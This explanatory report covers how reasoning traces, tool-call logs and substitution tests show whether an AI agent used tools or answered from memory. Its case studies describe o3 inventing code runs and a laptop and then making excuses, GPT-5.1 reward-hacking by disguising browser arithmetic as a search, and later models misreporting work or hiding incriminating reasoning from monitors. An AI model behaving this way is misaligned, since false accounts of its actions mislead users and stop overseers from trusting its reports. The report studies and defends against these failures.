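# Inspecting reasoning traces to tell whether an AI system used tools or recalled answers from memory

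## What a trace records, and the ways an AI system can reach an answer

A large language model is a program that produces text a small piece at a time. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine which piece comes next. They are set during training, when the program learns to predict a vast collection of text. The model can later reproduce much of the information in that text. For example, it will usually name the capital of France without looking it up. Developers also connect models to tools such as search engines, code interpreters and databases. An AI agent is a system in which a model uses such tools over several steps to complete a task.

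An agent's correct answer may come from a web page, a calculation, or the model's weights, with the web page left unused. The final text often looks the same in each case. To identify the source, researchers read the records the system leaves and sometimes rerun the task under changed conditions.

### The tool loop

The model depends on other software to search the web or run code. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes the process. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, ordinary software carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation as input for the model. The model can then output another request or write an answer. Some tools run on the application developer's machines. Others, including Anthropic's web search and code execution, run on the provider's servers,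 and the developer receives a record of what ran and what it returned.

Most current models also write reasoning before and between their tool calls, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate such reasoning with calls to a simple Wikipedia interface while it answered questions and checked facts. They reported fewer invented facts than with reasoning alone, and records that people could interpret more easily than a list of actions. The second benefit assumes that the written reasoning explains the actions, and later research has cast doubt on that assumption.

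The whole ordered record of one task is its trajectory. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, write it in this form:

```
H = {q, (τ0, a0, o0), (τ1, a1, o1), ..., (τT, aT)}
```

Here q is the question. Each step has some reasoning τ, an action a such as a search, and an observation o, which is whatever the tool returned. The last action is the final answer, and no observation follows it. The model generates all reasoning and actions from everything that came before, so the answer at the tenth step can still be affected by a page returned at the second, or by the model's own earlier sentences, whether or not they are true.

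A short invented trajectory looks like this:

```
q    In what year did the Forth Bridge open?
τ0   I should look this up to be sure of the date.
a0   search("Forth Bridge opening date")
o0   "The Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland, opened on 4 March 1890."
τ1   The page gives 4 March 1890.
a1   The Forth Bridge opened in 1890.
```

The date in these six lines could have come from the search, as most readers would conclude, or from memory. The bridge is famous, and the same model might well have written 1890 without searching.

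### Three records with different authors

The software around the model writes the tool-call log, which lists each call, its arguments and its result. The model writes the reasoning trace and the final answer. The answer may include an account of how the model reached it, such as "I checked two sources", "I ran the code", or a citation attached to a sentence.

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), classifies the entries in an agent's history by where they come from. The running software emits some entries, people or other models infer others afterwards, and the agent declares the rest about itself. The survey ranks the declared entries as the weakest evidence.

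In an ordinary set-up, the model cannot log a tool call that never ran. But a tool can return false information, and the software can cut results short or fail to store them. Whoever holds the log can also edit it, and the survey found no mention of signing or other protection against tampering in the descriptions of the logging systems it reviewed. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, Claude Opus 5 can occasionally write a tool call as plain text when its reasoning is switched off. The software then receives no structured request and runs nothing, but someone skimming the output could mistake the text for a real call.

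Any part of a reasoning trace can be wrong. The trace may describe a check that never took place or contain a sum that does not add up, and a sensible argument in it may have had no effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues' survey describes the trace as "an artifact the model emitted, not an observation of the computation" behind the output. Faithfulness is the usual term for the degree to which a stated reason, step or citation reflects what produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, separates faithfulness from plausibility, since an explanation can be fluent and persuasive but omit the computations that mattered. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results vary between tasks and models.

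The final answer can also be wrong in the same ways about how the system reached it. If it reports a search that is missing from a complete log, the report is false. But if it credits a page that a search did return, the log doesn't show whether the page influenced the answer.

Outsiders seldom see all three records. A person using a chatbot sees the final answer, perhaps with links. A developer who pays for access to the model normally sees the tool calls as well. The provider usually keeps the full reasoning. As of November 2026, no setting on Anthropic's service returns Claude's raw chain of thought. A second model summarizes it, and many Claude models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks. OpenAI also withholds its models' raw reasoning and supplies a summary on request. Anthropic states that its summaries keep the key ideas, but they may drop a detail that an investigator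 needs, such as a passing remark that the answer looked familiar.

This is one reason so much of the research uses open systems. Wang and colleagues ran the main experiments in their contamination study on Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent, partly because they could read every query, visited page and reasoning step. For the commercial agents in the same study, they had only final answers, summaries and lists of visited addresses.

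### Five routes to an answer

An AI system can reach an answer in five ways. In recall, it produces the answer from what training stored in its weights. In retrieval, it takes the answer from a document or data source that a tool returned during the task. In computation, it works the answer out during the task, either by running code or through reasoning steps that the answer depends on. It can also copy a leaked answer from material that gives away the solution to a test. Finally, it can invent an answer, writing something of the right form with no adequate basis.

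The table follows two questions through all five. The product of 847 and 293 is 248,171.

| Route | "In what year did the Forth Bridge open?" | "What is 847 × 293?" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | No call, or a call whose result plays no part; then 1890 | No call and no working; 248,171 appears at once |
| Retrieval | A search, a page that states the date, then 1890 | A query to a table of stored products, then 248,171 |
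| Computation | A page that mentions the bridge's centenary in 1990, a subtraction, then 1890 | A line of code and its output, or written steps: 254,100 − 5,929 = 248,171 |
| Copying a leaked answer | A page or file with the test question next to its answer, then 1890 | The answer sheet for the same set of sums, then 248,171 |
| Invention | No source for the date; a plausible year such as 1887 | No working, or working that does not lead to the result; a number of about the right size, such as 248,731 |

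Several of these cells are hard to tell apart in practice. A model that prints 248,171 with no working may have recalled the product from training or calculated it inside the network, and the trajectory looks the same either way. Invention can also look like recall, because a guess is sometimes right. Blind guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test succeeds a quarter of the time. Real trajectories also mix the routes. For example, an agent may recall the name of a bridge, retrieve two dates and subtract one from the other.

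Users often want a model to answer from memory. Anthropic advises that a general-knowledge question does not need a tool. In an example in OpenAI's documentation, a model names the capital of France without calling a tool, after a reasoning summary that describes the answer as a well-known fact. Recall becomes a problem when the fact has changed since training, when the user has asked for a source, or when a test is meant to measure something other than memory.

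Test material can leak to a model in two ways. In training contamination, test questions or answers were in the model's training data, so a right answer may reflect earlier exposure to the test. In search-time contamination, a search that the model makes during the test returns material derived from the test itself. Someone reading the trajectory can find this second kind of leak, because the leaked text appears in an observation. Training contamination may leave no evidence in the trajectory, since the model gives a memorised answer in the same way as any other recalled fact.

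Models invent answers often enough that researchers can measure it. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports an experiment on 200 questions that Qwen2.5, a small open model, had failed in all five attempts without tools. In a further run without tools, the 7-billion-weight version answered 62% of them wrongly, and the 3-billion-weight version 68%. When the models could call tools selectively, these rates fell to 41% and 50%. The rates don't apply to questions in general, because the experimenters chose questions the models had failed, but they do show that a definite answer is weak evidence that the model had any basis for it.

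### Three questions that need different evidence

An investigator looking at the Forth Bridge trajectory can ask whether the model called a tool, whether the result contained the answer, and whether the answer depended on the result. The investigator can answer the first question from a complete log. The second requires comparing the result with the answer, and people can disagree about it when a page only implies the date. Reading alone can't establish whether the answer depended on the result.

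Wang and colleagues' survey makes similar distinctions with the terms Use, Support and Depend-on. Use records that the software gave a document to the model. Support holds when the document's content justifies the claim, whether or not any agent read the document. Depend-on is a claim about what would have happened without the document. A reasoning step may be given ten passages and depend on only one. A search result can also change an agent's decision without justifying it, which is dependence without support.

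Dependence is therefore a counterfactual. An answer y depended on a tool result r if y would have been different, or less likely, had the result been some other r′:

```
P(y | q, r′) < P(y | q, r)
```

The definition uses probabilities because most systems choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Because a single changed answer may be due to chance, experimenters either repeat the run many times or make the model always pick its most probable next word. To test directly whether the answer depends on the tool's output, they change what the tool returns and see whether the answer changes with it. This is called a substitution test.

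The result then depends on the choice of r′. Suppose a model read 1890 off the page but would also have recalled the date. If the page is removed, the model still answers 1890, so the page appears unused. If the date on the page is changed to 1893, the same model may answer 1893. *ProvenAI* (2026) uses removal. It scores the correctness of an answer, the match between its citations and the expected sources, and the influence of each source. It defines influence as a change in the answer or its citations when that source is removed. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replace a value throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and ask again. If the model repeats the original value, they count the answer as coming from memory.

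Their results depended on the size of the change. When the false dates were two to five years from the truth, a Qwen2.5 model with about 7 billion weights kept its original answer in 4.6% of the cases the method could decide. When the dates were off by 120 to 200 years, it did so in 16.3%. A plausible explanation is that the model discounts an absurd page but would have followed a believable one. A finding of dependence or independence is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the change the experimenters made.

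Experiments can also give a model a tool result that conflicts with its memory. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 542 factual questions, first without a tool and then with a tool result that the experimenters controlled. Four of the five had further training to follow instructions. When these four had the right answer from memory and the tool returned a wrong one, they kept the right answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. When their remembered answer was wrong and the tool's was right, they followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases. For these models, the tool result usually decided the answer. However, all of them are small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and Abbas and colleagues found that larger models answered from memory more often, so the figures are weak evidence about the largest systems now in use.

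### What depends on the distinction

A test score can mislead about an AI system's ability when the system reaches the answer in a way the test's designers did not intend. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, give the example of an agent that fixes a software bug. The agent may have understood the bug or copied the fix from the project's version history, and it passes the test either way.

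Comparing scores with and without tools gives only limited information about how a model reached its answers. Wang and colleagues' contamination study cites results for Grok 4, a model from the company xAI, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with web access. Web access helped overall, but the gap doesn't show how many of the extra right answers came from research and how many from copies of the test. The score without tools may also include answers the model memorised from test material in its training data.

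A citation is correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful only if the source also influenced the claim. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes citations that are correct but not faithful, in which the model recalls an answer from training and attaches a document that happens to confirm it. A reader who follows the link finds agreement and takes this as evidence that the answer was based on the document. If the recalled answer was outdated or mistaken, the reader could not tell from the wording.

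Across six small open models, Abbas and colleagues found that 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory rather than the retrieved passages. In the four models with at least 3 billion weights, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, close to the rate for claims from the passages. An automated checker that tests whether the retrieved text supports a claim did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart for any of the six models.

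Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words of a model's answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article was still available. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth set drawn from general web pages.

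The test is a little harsh, since four copied words may sometimes carry enough of a claim to make the altered passage look like a reasonable source. On this test, three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding right answers cited no more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse.

For oversight, differences between the records can matter more than the answer. If a supervisor approves a change to a program because the agent reported that all tests passed, they are relying on the agent's own account, and only the log can show whether any test ran. Kirgis and colleagues raise a harder case, in which two agents give the same honest answer but one first reasoned about deceiving its evaluators. Their tool calls may also be identical, in which case only the reasoning trace could show the difference, and providers withhold that record most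 often.

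## OpenAI's o3: claims of running code that was never run

In April 2025, Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies the behaviour of AI systems, published an investigation of a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released the same month. Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that o3 often described actions it had never taken and defended these descriptions in detail when a user questioned them. Many of these actions involved running code, which the tested version could not do because it had no code interpreter or any other tool.

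The researchers gathered more than a thousand conversations. The user's side was written either by a person or by an AI investigator, a second language model instructed to play the user and draw out unusual behaviour. The researchers then searched the transcripts with Docent, Transluce's software, which *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents as a quick way to find unexpected behaviour in the records of AI agents. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT, and to have copied the numbers into its answer. In one reply, it said the laptop was a 2021 MacBook Pro.

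The count shows that the claim was not an isolated case, but it does not measure how often such claims occur in ordinary use. Some of the conversations came from investigators looking for problems, and an automated search can miss cases or include doubtful ones. Unlike the model in those conversations, the released o3 can run Python in ChatGPT, so its statement that it ran a program may be true, and a reader needs the tool-call log to check.

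### The prime-number conversation

In one published conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. The model gave a number and presented it as prime. When the user questioned this, o3 replied that it had overwhelming statistical evidence.

Tests such as Miller–Rabin can provide that kind of evidence. Miller–Rabin puts a number through repeated rounds, and a number that is not prime has at most a one in four chance of passing any one round. Its chance of passing 40 independent rounds is below one in a million billion billion. But o3 had no tool for running the rounds.

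When the user pressed for details, o3 claimed to have checked the number with SymPy, a Python mathematics library, and wrote what looked like the program's output, including performance figures. Real output would have appeared as an observation in the trajectory, but this output was part of o3's own message. A user who sees only the conversation could easily miss the difference because the text looks the same.

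The number was divisible by 3, which anyone can check by adding up its digits, and any working primality test would have rejected it. o3 still claimed that it had run code. It attributed the error to a typo made while copying the number, then wrote that it had generated a genuine prime but lost it through a clipboard fault. It also wrote that it could not recover the original because it had already closed the interpreter.

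Each new excuse explains the missing evidence without withdrawing the original claim, so asking the model more questions could not have settled whether it ran the code. Checking the number exposed the false claim only because the number was not prime. About one in 230 numbers of around a hundred digits is prime, so a guess will occasionally be right. If o3 had guessed a prime, its answer would have been correct, but its account of how it found the number would still have been false.

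### Possible causes

Chowdhury and colleagues offered several hypotheses, some of which apply to any language model. Training text contains many descriptions of programs people have run, and a model can reproduce such descriptions where they don't apply. Human raters who score answers during training often cannot check whether an action took place, so they may reward a convincing account of one. Models also tend to accept a user's assumptions, including that a program exists. And a model trained with a code tool may act as though it still has one after the developer removes it.

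Other hypotheses concern OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, which include o3. OpenAI trains these models partly by rewarding correct final answers, which can favour a confident guess over admitting failure, since the guess is sometimes right. Imitating a code tool inside the reasoning may even improve accuracy on some training tasks.

The researchers also pointed out that the software discards the model's reasoning after each reply. When the user asks how o3 found the number, o3 receives the earlier messages but not the reasoning that led to the number, which it would need to give a true explanation. This could account for the growing detail in the later replies about the prime, though not for a false claim in a first reply.

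Only OpenAI could have tested the explanations about training directly, by training o3 differently. The Transluce researchers compared models and found that the o-series, including the earlier o1 and o3-mini, falsely claimed more often than OpenAI's GPT-series models to have used a code tool. This result fits the hypotheses about reasoning models but can't distinguish between them, because the two families differ both in their training and in whether they produce reasoning that can be discarded.

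Users soon reported similar behaviour from the released model. Mowshowitz (2025) collected examples in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. In one, o3 claimed to have made several phone calls within eight seconds to ask about the oatmeal at a coffee shop. Another user asked about an alternate candidate's chances for a scholarship, and o3 cited private chats and in-person conversations as its sources.

A commenter on the essay disputed the word "lying" for some of these cases. o3 had told the commenter that it spent a weekend reading some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. To the commenter, this looked like a model improvising the part of a human, because the claim could deceive nobody, gained nothing, and might have been true if a person had done the task. The commenter accepted that the claims about the laptop and the phone calls are harder to explain this way, because a user who believed them might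 trust the answer more. Another user in Mowshowitz's collection reported that o3's visible reasoning on a hard puzzle had included a plan to make up an answer. If that report is accurate, improvisation does not explain every case.

A reasoning trace may help investigators tell whether a model planned to mislead or improvised a detail, but they can identify a false report without knowing which. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for a later model, defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. This definition does not require intent to deceive.

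### Matching claims to the log

For a model that does have tools, an investigator can test its account of its own actions by comparing the final answer with the tool-call log. The work has four steps:

1. Copy out each statement in the answer that reports an action requiring a tool, with one action to a line.
2. Look in the log for a call that could be that action.
3. Compare the call's arguments with what the answer says the system did, and its result with what the answer says the system found.
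4. Label the claim *supported* if they agree, *contradicted* if a relevant call exists but differs from the claim, and *absent* if there is no such call.

Suppose a user asks an agent for the smallest prime number above 8,050. In this invented example, the agent has a Python tool and a search tool, and the complete log contains two calls:

```
call 1   python: trial_division(8051)   →   composite, 83 × 97
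call 2   python: trial_division(8053)   →   prime
```

The agent answers: "It is 8,053. I tested 8,051 and 8,053 in Python, using 40 rounds of the Miller–Rabin test, and confirmed the result against an online list of primes." The agent didn't need to test 8,052, which is even, and its answer is right, but its account of the work is partly false.

| Claim in the answer | What the log contains | Label |
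|---|---|---|
| Tested 8,051 and 8,053 in Python | Both calls, with results that fit the answer | Supported |
| Used 40 rounds of Miller–Rabin | Both calls used trial division, a different method | Contradicted |
| Confirmed the result against an online list | No search or page visit | Absent |

Extracting the claims takes more judgement than this example suggests. "I checked the arithmetic" may refer to steps in the reasoning trace, in which case a missing tool call is not evidence that the claim is false. "I tested it thoroughly" does not specify which test was run. Some answers only imply an action, so there is no sentence to extract. For example, a model that answers "14" to a question about a chart implies that it saw the chart.

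Comparing arguments and results matters because a call of the right kind can still fail to support the claim. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. When someone challenged this, Sol found that the script assigned the known target value directly instead of computing it from the integral. A reviewer who checked only that a script existed might have passed the claim.

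Labels can also be wrong because the investigator matched a claim to the wrong call. If an agent's tests fail twice and then pass, the agent may truthfully report that they passed, but the report would look false if matched to an earlier run. An investigator therefore has to keep the calls in order and note which version of a file each test used. A language model can do this for many trajectories, but it also makes mistakes.

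### Broken tools and missing images

OpenAI's tests avoid much of this matching by controlling what the model can do. If a browsing tool returns only errors, the experimenters can interpret the model's answer knowing that it received no page.

For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI gave models questions that required tools such as a web browser, then disabled the tools or made them return error codes. In another test, it removed all the images from CharXiv, a collection of questions about charts. It also gave models programming tasks with obstacles they could not overcome. OpenAI classified each response as deceptive or not and compared o3 with gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family.

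| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Chart questions with the images removed | 87% | 9% |
| Programming tasks with obstacles | 47% | 17% |

After o3, OpenAI added training aimed at these failures. It gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some were programming tasks that lacked a network connection or necessary hardware, or that were too large. In others, the tools were broken or the user's request lacked something essential, such as an image. A model rewarded only for correct answers earns more by guessing than by admitting that it cannot complete a task, because a guess is sometimes right.

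The tests closely resemble the training, so the large improvements may partly reflect practice with the same kinds of situation. The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, a question set from outside OpenAI that includes many questions with no proper answer. Of those questions, o3 declined to answer 44% and gpt-5-thinking 53%. This suggests the training carried over only in part, although declining to answer a badly posed question is a somewhat different skill from admitting that a tool failed.

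OpenAI also measured these rates in situations it had constructed to provoke deception. In a sample of conversations representing ordinary use, an automated monitor of the models' reasoning flagged some kind of deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's.

If the browser fails, a model may still recall the fact from training, and its answer is honest if it says so. Otherwise, the user is left to assume that the model looked the fact up. Tests with broken tools can therefore catch undisclosed recall as well as invented answers, depending on how the grader treats correct answers.

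### The same tests on later models

The improvement did not hold on every test. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) compared GPT-5.1 Thinking with GPT-5.2 Thinking. With a broken browser, the deception rate fell only from 9.4% to 9.1%. When the image was missing and the prompt required a strict answer format, the rate rose from 34.3% to 88.8%.

Given an instruction such as "Only output an integer", a model that can't see the image must either break the instruction or invent a number. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 prioritized the instruction. The format explains only part of the change, because the rate still rose from 34.1% to 54% under more lenient instructions. A model can evidently become less likely to report that an image is missing while remaining just as likely to report that its browser failed.

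On the programming test, the deception rate rose from 17.6% to 25.6%, but some of the tasks did not match the code the model had to work on. In those cases, GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole missing program from scratch. OpenAI called this unintended but arguably benign, since the model had tried to do what the user asked and had not falsely claimed success. The deception rate therefore includes some responses that were not false reports.

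In 2026, OpenAI also estimated rates of deception by having a new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and labelling the results automatically (OpenAI, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). With this method, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) found that some rates were higher than for GPT-5.4 and others were lower. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast about 30% fewer cases of misrepresented work than for GPT-5.5. It compared many categories of behaviour without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which makes it more likely that some apparent changes are due to chance.

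GPT-5.6 Sol also exposed a weakness in checking reasoning traces alone. In the Flaky Tools tasks, a monitor given only the trace had to predict whether the model would disclose a tool failure. In the missed cases that OpenAI examined, Sol often recognised in its reasoning that the tools were unavailable, but treated the failure as temporary, considered workarounds or planned to disclose it. Its final response could then present unverified work as complete. GPT-5.5 had more often stated outright in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes, so the same monitor caught it more easily. Comparing the final answer with the log would catch false claims by either model.

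OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) again reports a test with a broken search tool. OpenAI gave each model tasks that would normally require a search, made the tool unavailable, and measured how often the final message failed to acknowledge this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. On programming tasks chosen to tempt a model into dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, including by falsely reporting actions, checks and access to tools. Both models ran at their highest reasoning setting, without the standard instructions that OpenAI adds to its own products to discourage such behaviour.

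These tests suggest that training can reduce the failure Transluce described in o3, but the equation in the research draft shows that it still occurs. Reasoning traces are also becoming a less dependable way to find it. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the content of its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there, so checkers have to rely more on the log.

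### Complete logs and tool receipts

A missing call proves a claim false only if the log would have recorded any such call. The Transluce researchers could be sure of this because o3 had no tools. In a working system, an agent may pass part of a task to a second agent whose calls go into a separate log. A provider may run a search on its own servers and return only a summary, or the software may delete old entries to save space. An investigator who doesn't know about the second log will label the call as absent even though the claim is true.

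An editable log is also weak evidence in a dispute. A developer could delete a failed test or insert a successful one. An agent could in principle do the same if it has permission to write to the log.

Tool receipts are a possible remedy. A receipt is a short record that the tool, or the software that runs it, issues for each call and that the model cannot forge. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length fingerprint. Changing one character of the text changes the fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second text that matches a given one. A simple design looks like this:

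```
rᵢ = (i, tool, time, H(argumentsᵢ), H(resultᵢ), H(rᵢ₋₁))
sᵢ = MAC(k, rᵢ)
```

Here rᵢ is the receipt for call i, H is the hash function, and sᵢ is a code the software calculates from the receipt and a secret key k. The model never receives the key. To check a claim, a verifier hashes the stored arguments and result, compares these hashes with the fingerprints in the receipt, and recalculates the code. If anyone has altered a digit in the result, the fingerprints no longer match. If a model imitates a receipt in its answer, as o3 imitated SymPy's output, the code will be wrong.

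With a shared secret key, anyone who can check a receipt can also make one. A digital signature avoids this because the software signs with a private key, and outsiders verify the signature with a public key that cannot create new ones. This suits a customer who wants to check a provider's log without having to trust everyone else who can read it.

The last item in rᵢ links each receipt to the one before, so removing a call from the middle of the record breaks the chain, but removing calls from the end leaves the remaining links intact. To guard against this, the software can issue a signed closing record with the total number of calls, or regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the organisation. In the example of 8,053, a closing record showing two calls would support the conclusion that the agent never consulted an online list, provided it could reach the web only through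 tools that issue receipts.

Whoever controls the signing key can still sign a false record, or change the record and rebuild the whole chain, unless an outsider already holds a fingerprint of the original. An agent that can run commands on the computer storing the key may be able to read it, so the key should be kept on a separate machine. The receipt also covers only what the tool received and returned. For Sol's equation, a receipt could have certified that the script ran and printed the target value, but someone would still have had to read the code to discover that it never calculated the integral.

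## GPT-5.1: a browser call that was not a search

GPT-5.1 Thinking, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic and then behaved as though it had searched the web. OpenAI named this behaviour "calculator hacking". In these cases the log did contain a call to the right tool, whereas it contained no call that could match o3's claims about running code.

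OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes this behavior as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get reward during training in a way its developers did not intend. Sheahan and Carroll write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) that GPT-5.1 learned to call the search tool superficially. Training could teach this if it rewarded browser use without checking what the model used the browser for, because typing a sum into the browser would then get as much reward as a real search.

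OpenAI labelled the same behaviour "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" in the GPT-5.4 system card. Unlike a search, a calculation returns only a number, with no pages for the answer to cite.

### What the call looks like in the log

Suppose a user asks a model to look up the population density of Iceland. In this invented example, the complete log has one entry:

```
call 1   browser: "389000 / 103000"   →   3.7767
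```

The model answers: "I looked this up. Iceland has about 3.8 inhabitants per square kilometre."

The browser call's argument contains only two numbers and a division sign, with no search terms or web address, and the result is a single number with no page attached. The browser could not have supplied the population or the area, because the model had already put both figures into the call. Unless they appeared earlier in the conversation, they most likely came from the model's weights. The answer therefore combines recall with computation, but the model presents it as retrieval. A checker that only counts calls would still pass it, because the answer claims one look-up and the trace contains one browser call.

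A real search would leave entries more like these:

```
call 1   browser: search("Iceland population density")   →   five page titles with addresses
call 2   browser: open(page 2)   →   "... 3.8 inhabitants per square kilometre ..."
```

The two answers could be identical and both roughly correct. But if the model remembered a population figure that was ten years out of date, dividing it with a calculator would not correct the error.

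Under the labels used for o3's claims, "I looked this up" would count as contradicted. A simple program could catch many such cases by flagging every browser call whose argument contains only digits and arithmetic signs and whose result contains no page. It would miss a sum written out in words. It would also flag some honest replies, such as when the user asks for a division and the model does it in the browser and reports the result as a calculation. Calculator hacking also requires the model to pretend that it searched, and a checker can find that only by reading the reply.

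### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Measuring how often such cases occur in ordinary use is harder than finding one. Most safety tests use questions chosen because models tend to fail on them, so the failure rate in a test can be far higher than in ordinary use. Models can also often recognise a test and may behave differently in one.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's alternative, which replays real conversations with a model that the company has not yet released. For GPT-5.4, whose predecessor was GPT-5.2, the procedure went as follows:

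1. The researchers drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2. They kept each conversation up to and including the chosen message and removed everything after it.
2. They gave these openings to GPT-5.4, which wrote the next reply in an environment meant to resemble the real product.
3. An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that were not yet on the researchers' list.
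4. For each kind on the list, an automated grader with fixed instructions labelled the new reply. The grader was another model, GPT-5 Thinking. For deceptive behaviour, it read the reasoning trace as well as the reply. The share of replies it flagged became the forecast.
5. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on GPT-5.4's real replies and compared the rates.

The simulation covers a single reply in each conversation. The researchers tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

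They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, always in the Thinking version. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, API developers, and Codex, the company's coding agent. For technical reasons, they also excluded conversations with attached files. The rates therefore describe fairly ordinary chats and may not carry over to long coding tasks, in which an agent makes many more tool calls that it could misreport.

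The researchers used calculator hacking to check the audit in step 3. They simulated the release of GPT-5.1 after the fact, using conversations with GPT-5, and the audit detected the new behaviour. It was the only significant new misalignment that they knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period. Williams and colleagues treat this as limited evidence because it concerns only one fairly common behaviour. The audit would probably have missed the same behaviour if it had occurred once in a million replies.

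GPT-5.1 also used the browser as a calculator when Sheahan and Carroll replayed much older conversation openings from WildChat, a public collection that researchers gathered in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the chats. The rate was similar to that in real use. The cause must then lie largely in GPT-5.1 itself, since openings written two years before its release led to the same behaviour.

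Replayed conversations also look more like ordinary use than most tests do. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to label its own trajectories as tests or real traffic, it labeled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the trajectories from standard test sets as tests, depending on the set.

### Rates in ordinary conversations

The GPT-5.4 study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, several of which concern a model's statements to the user about its own work. The table gives the number of flagged replies per 100,000.

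| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, in use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work that was not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Claiming experiences in the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |

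The category of misstated or invented tool results would include o3's invented code runs. Its claim to have a MacBook would probably fall under experiences in the physical world, which also covers possessions.

Calculator hacking and false tool results each became about 3.2 times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In GPT-5.4, the graders flagged calculator hacking in about one reply in 2,800 and false tool results in about one in 480. These rates are shares of all replies, including the many in which the model had no reason to use a tool. The rates must be higher among replies that did involve a tool, but the study does not report them. Calculator hacking was even more common in GPT-5.1, where it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the series.

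The change of model may not explain the whole increase. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models. Users ask different questions at different times, and OpenAI changes its models' standing instructions. The largest changes between models did exceed the weekly variation, and a threefold rise is large by the standards of this study. But the GPT-5.4 figures come from two weeks in March 2026, and they could have been different in another two weeks.

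All of the figures also depend on the graders. OpenAI had validated them for earlier system cards, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they may be imperfect. When a behaviour is this rare, false alarms can outnumber true cases even if the false alarm rate is low. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations was causing false alarms in another category, in which a model presents something as fact although its reasoning indicates otherwise. A reply can presumably look invented when the name or place it refers to has been removed.

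### A forecast wrong by a factor of 21

The researchers measure a forecast f against the later rate r by dividing the larger by the smaller, so that a forecast twice too high and one twice too low have the same error:

```
error = max(f / r, r / f)

calculator hacking:     35.2 / 1.7    ≈ 21
false tool results:    206.8 / 198.2  ≈ 1.04
```

The median error across the models in the study was 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. The forecast rate was 1.7, compared with 11.0 for GPT-5.2, which suggested that the problem was disappearing, but it was about to triple.

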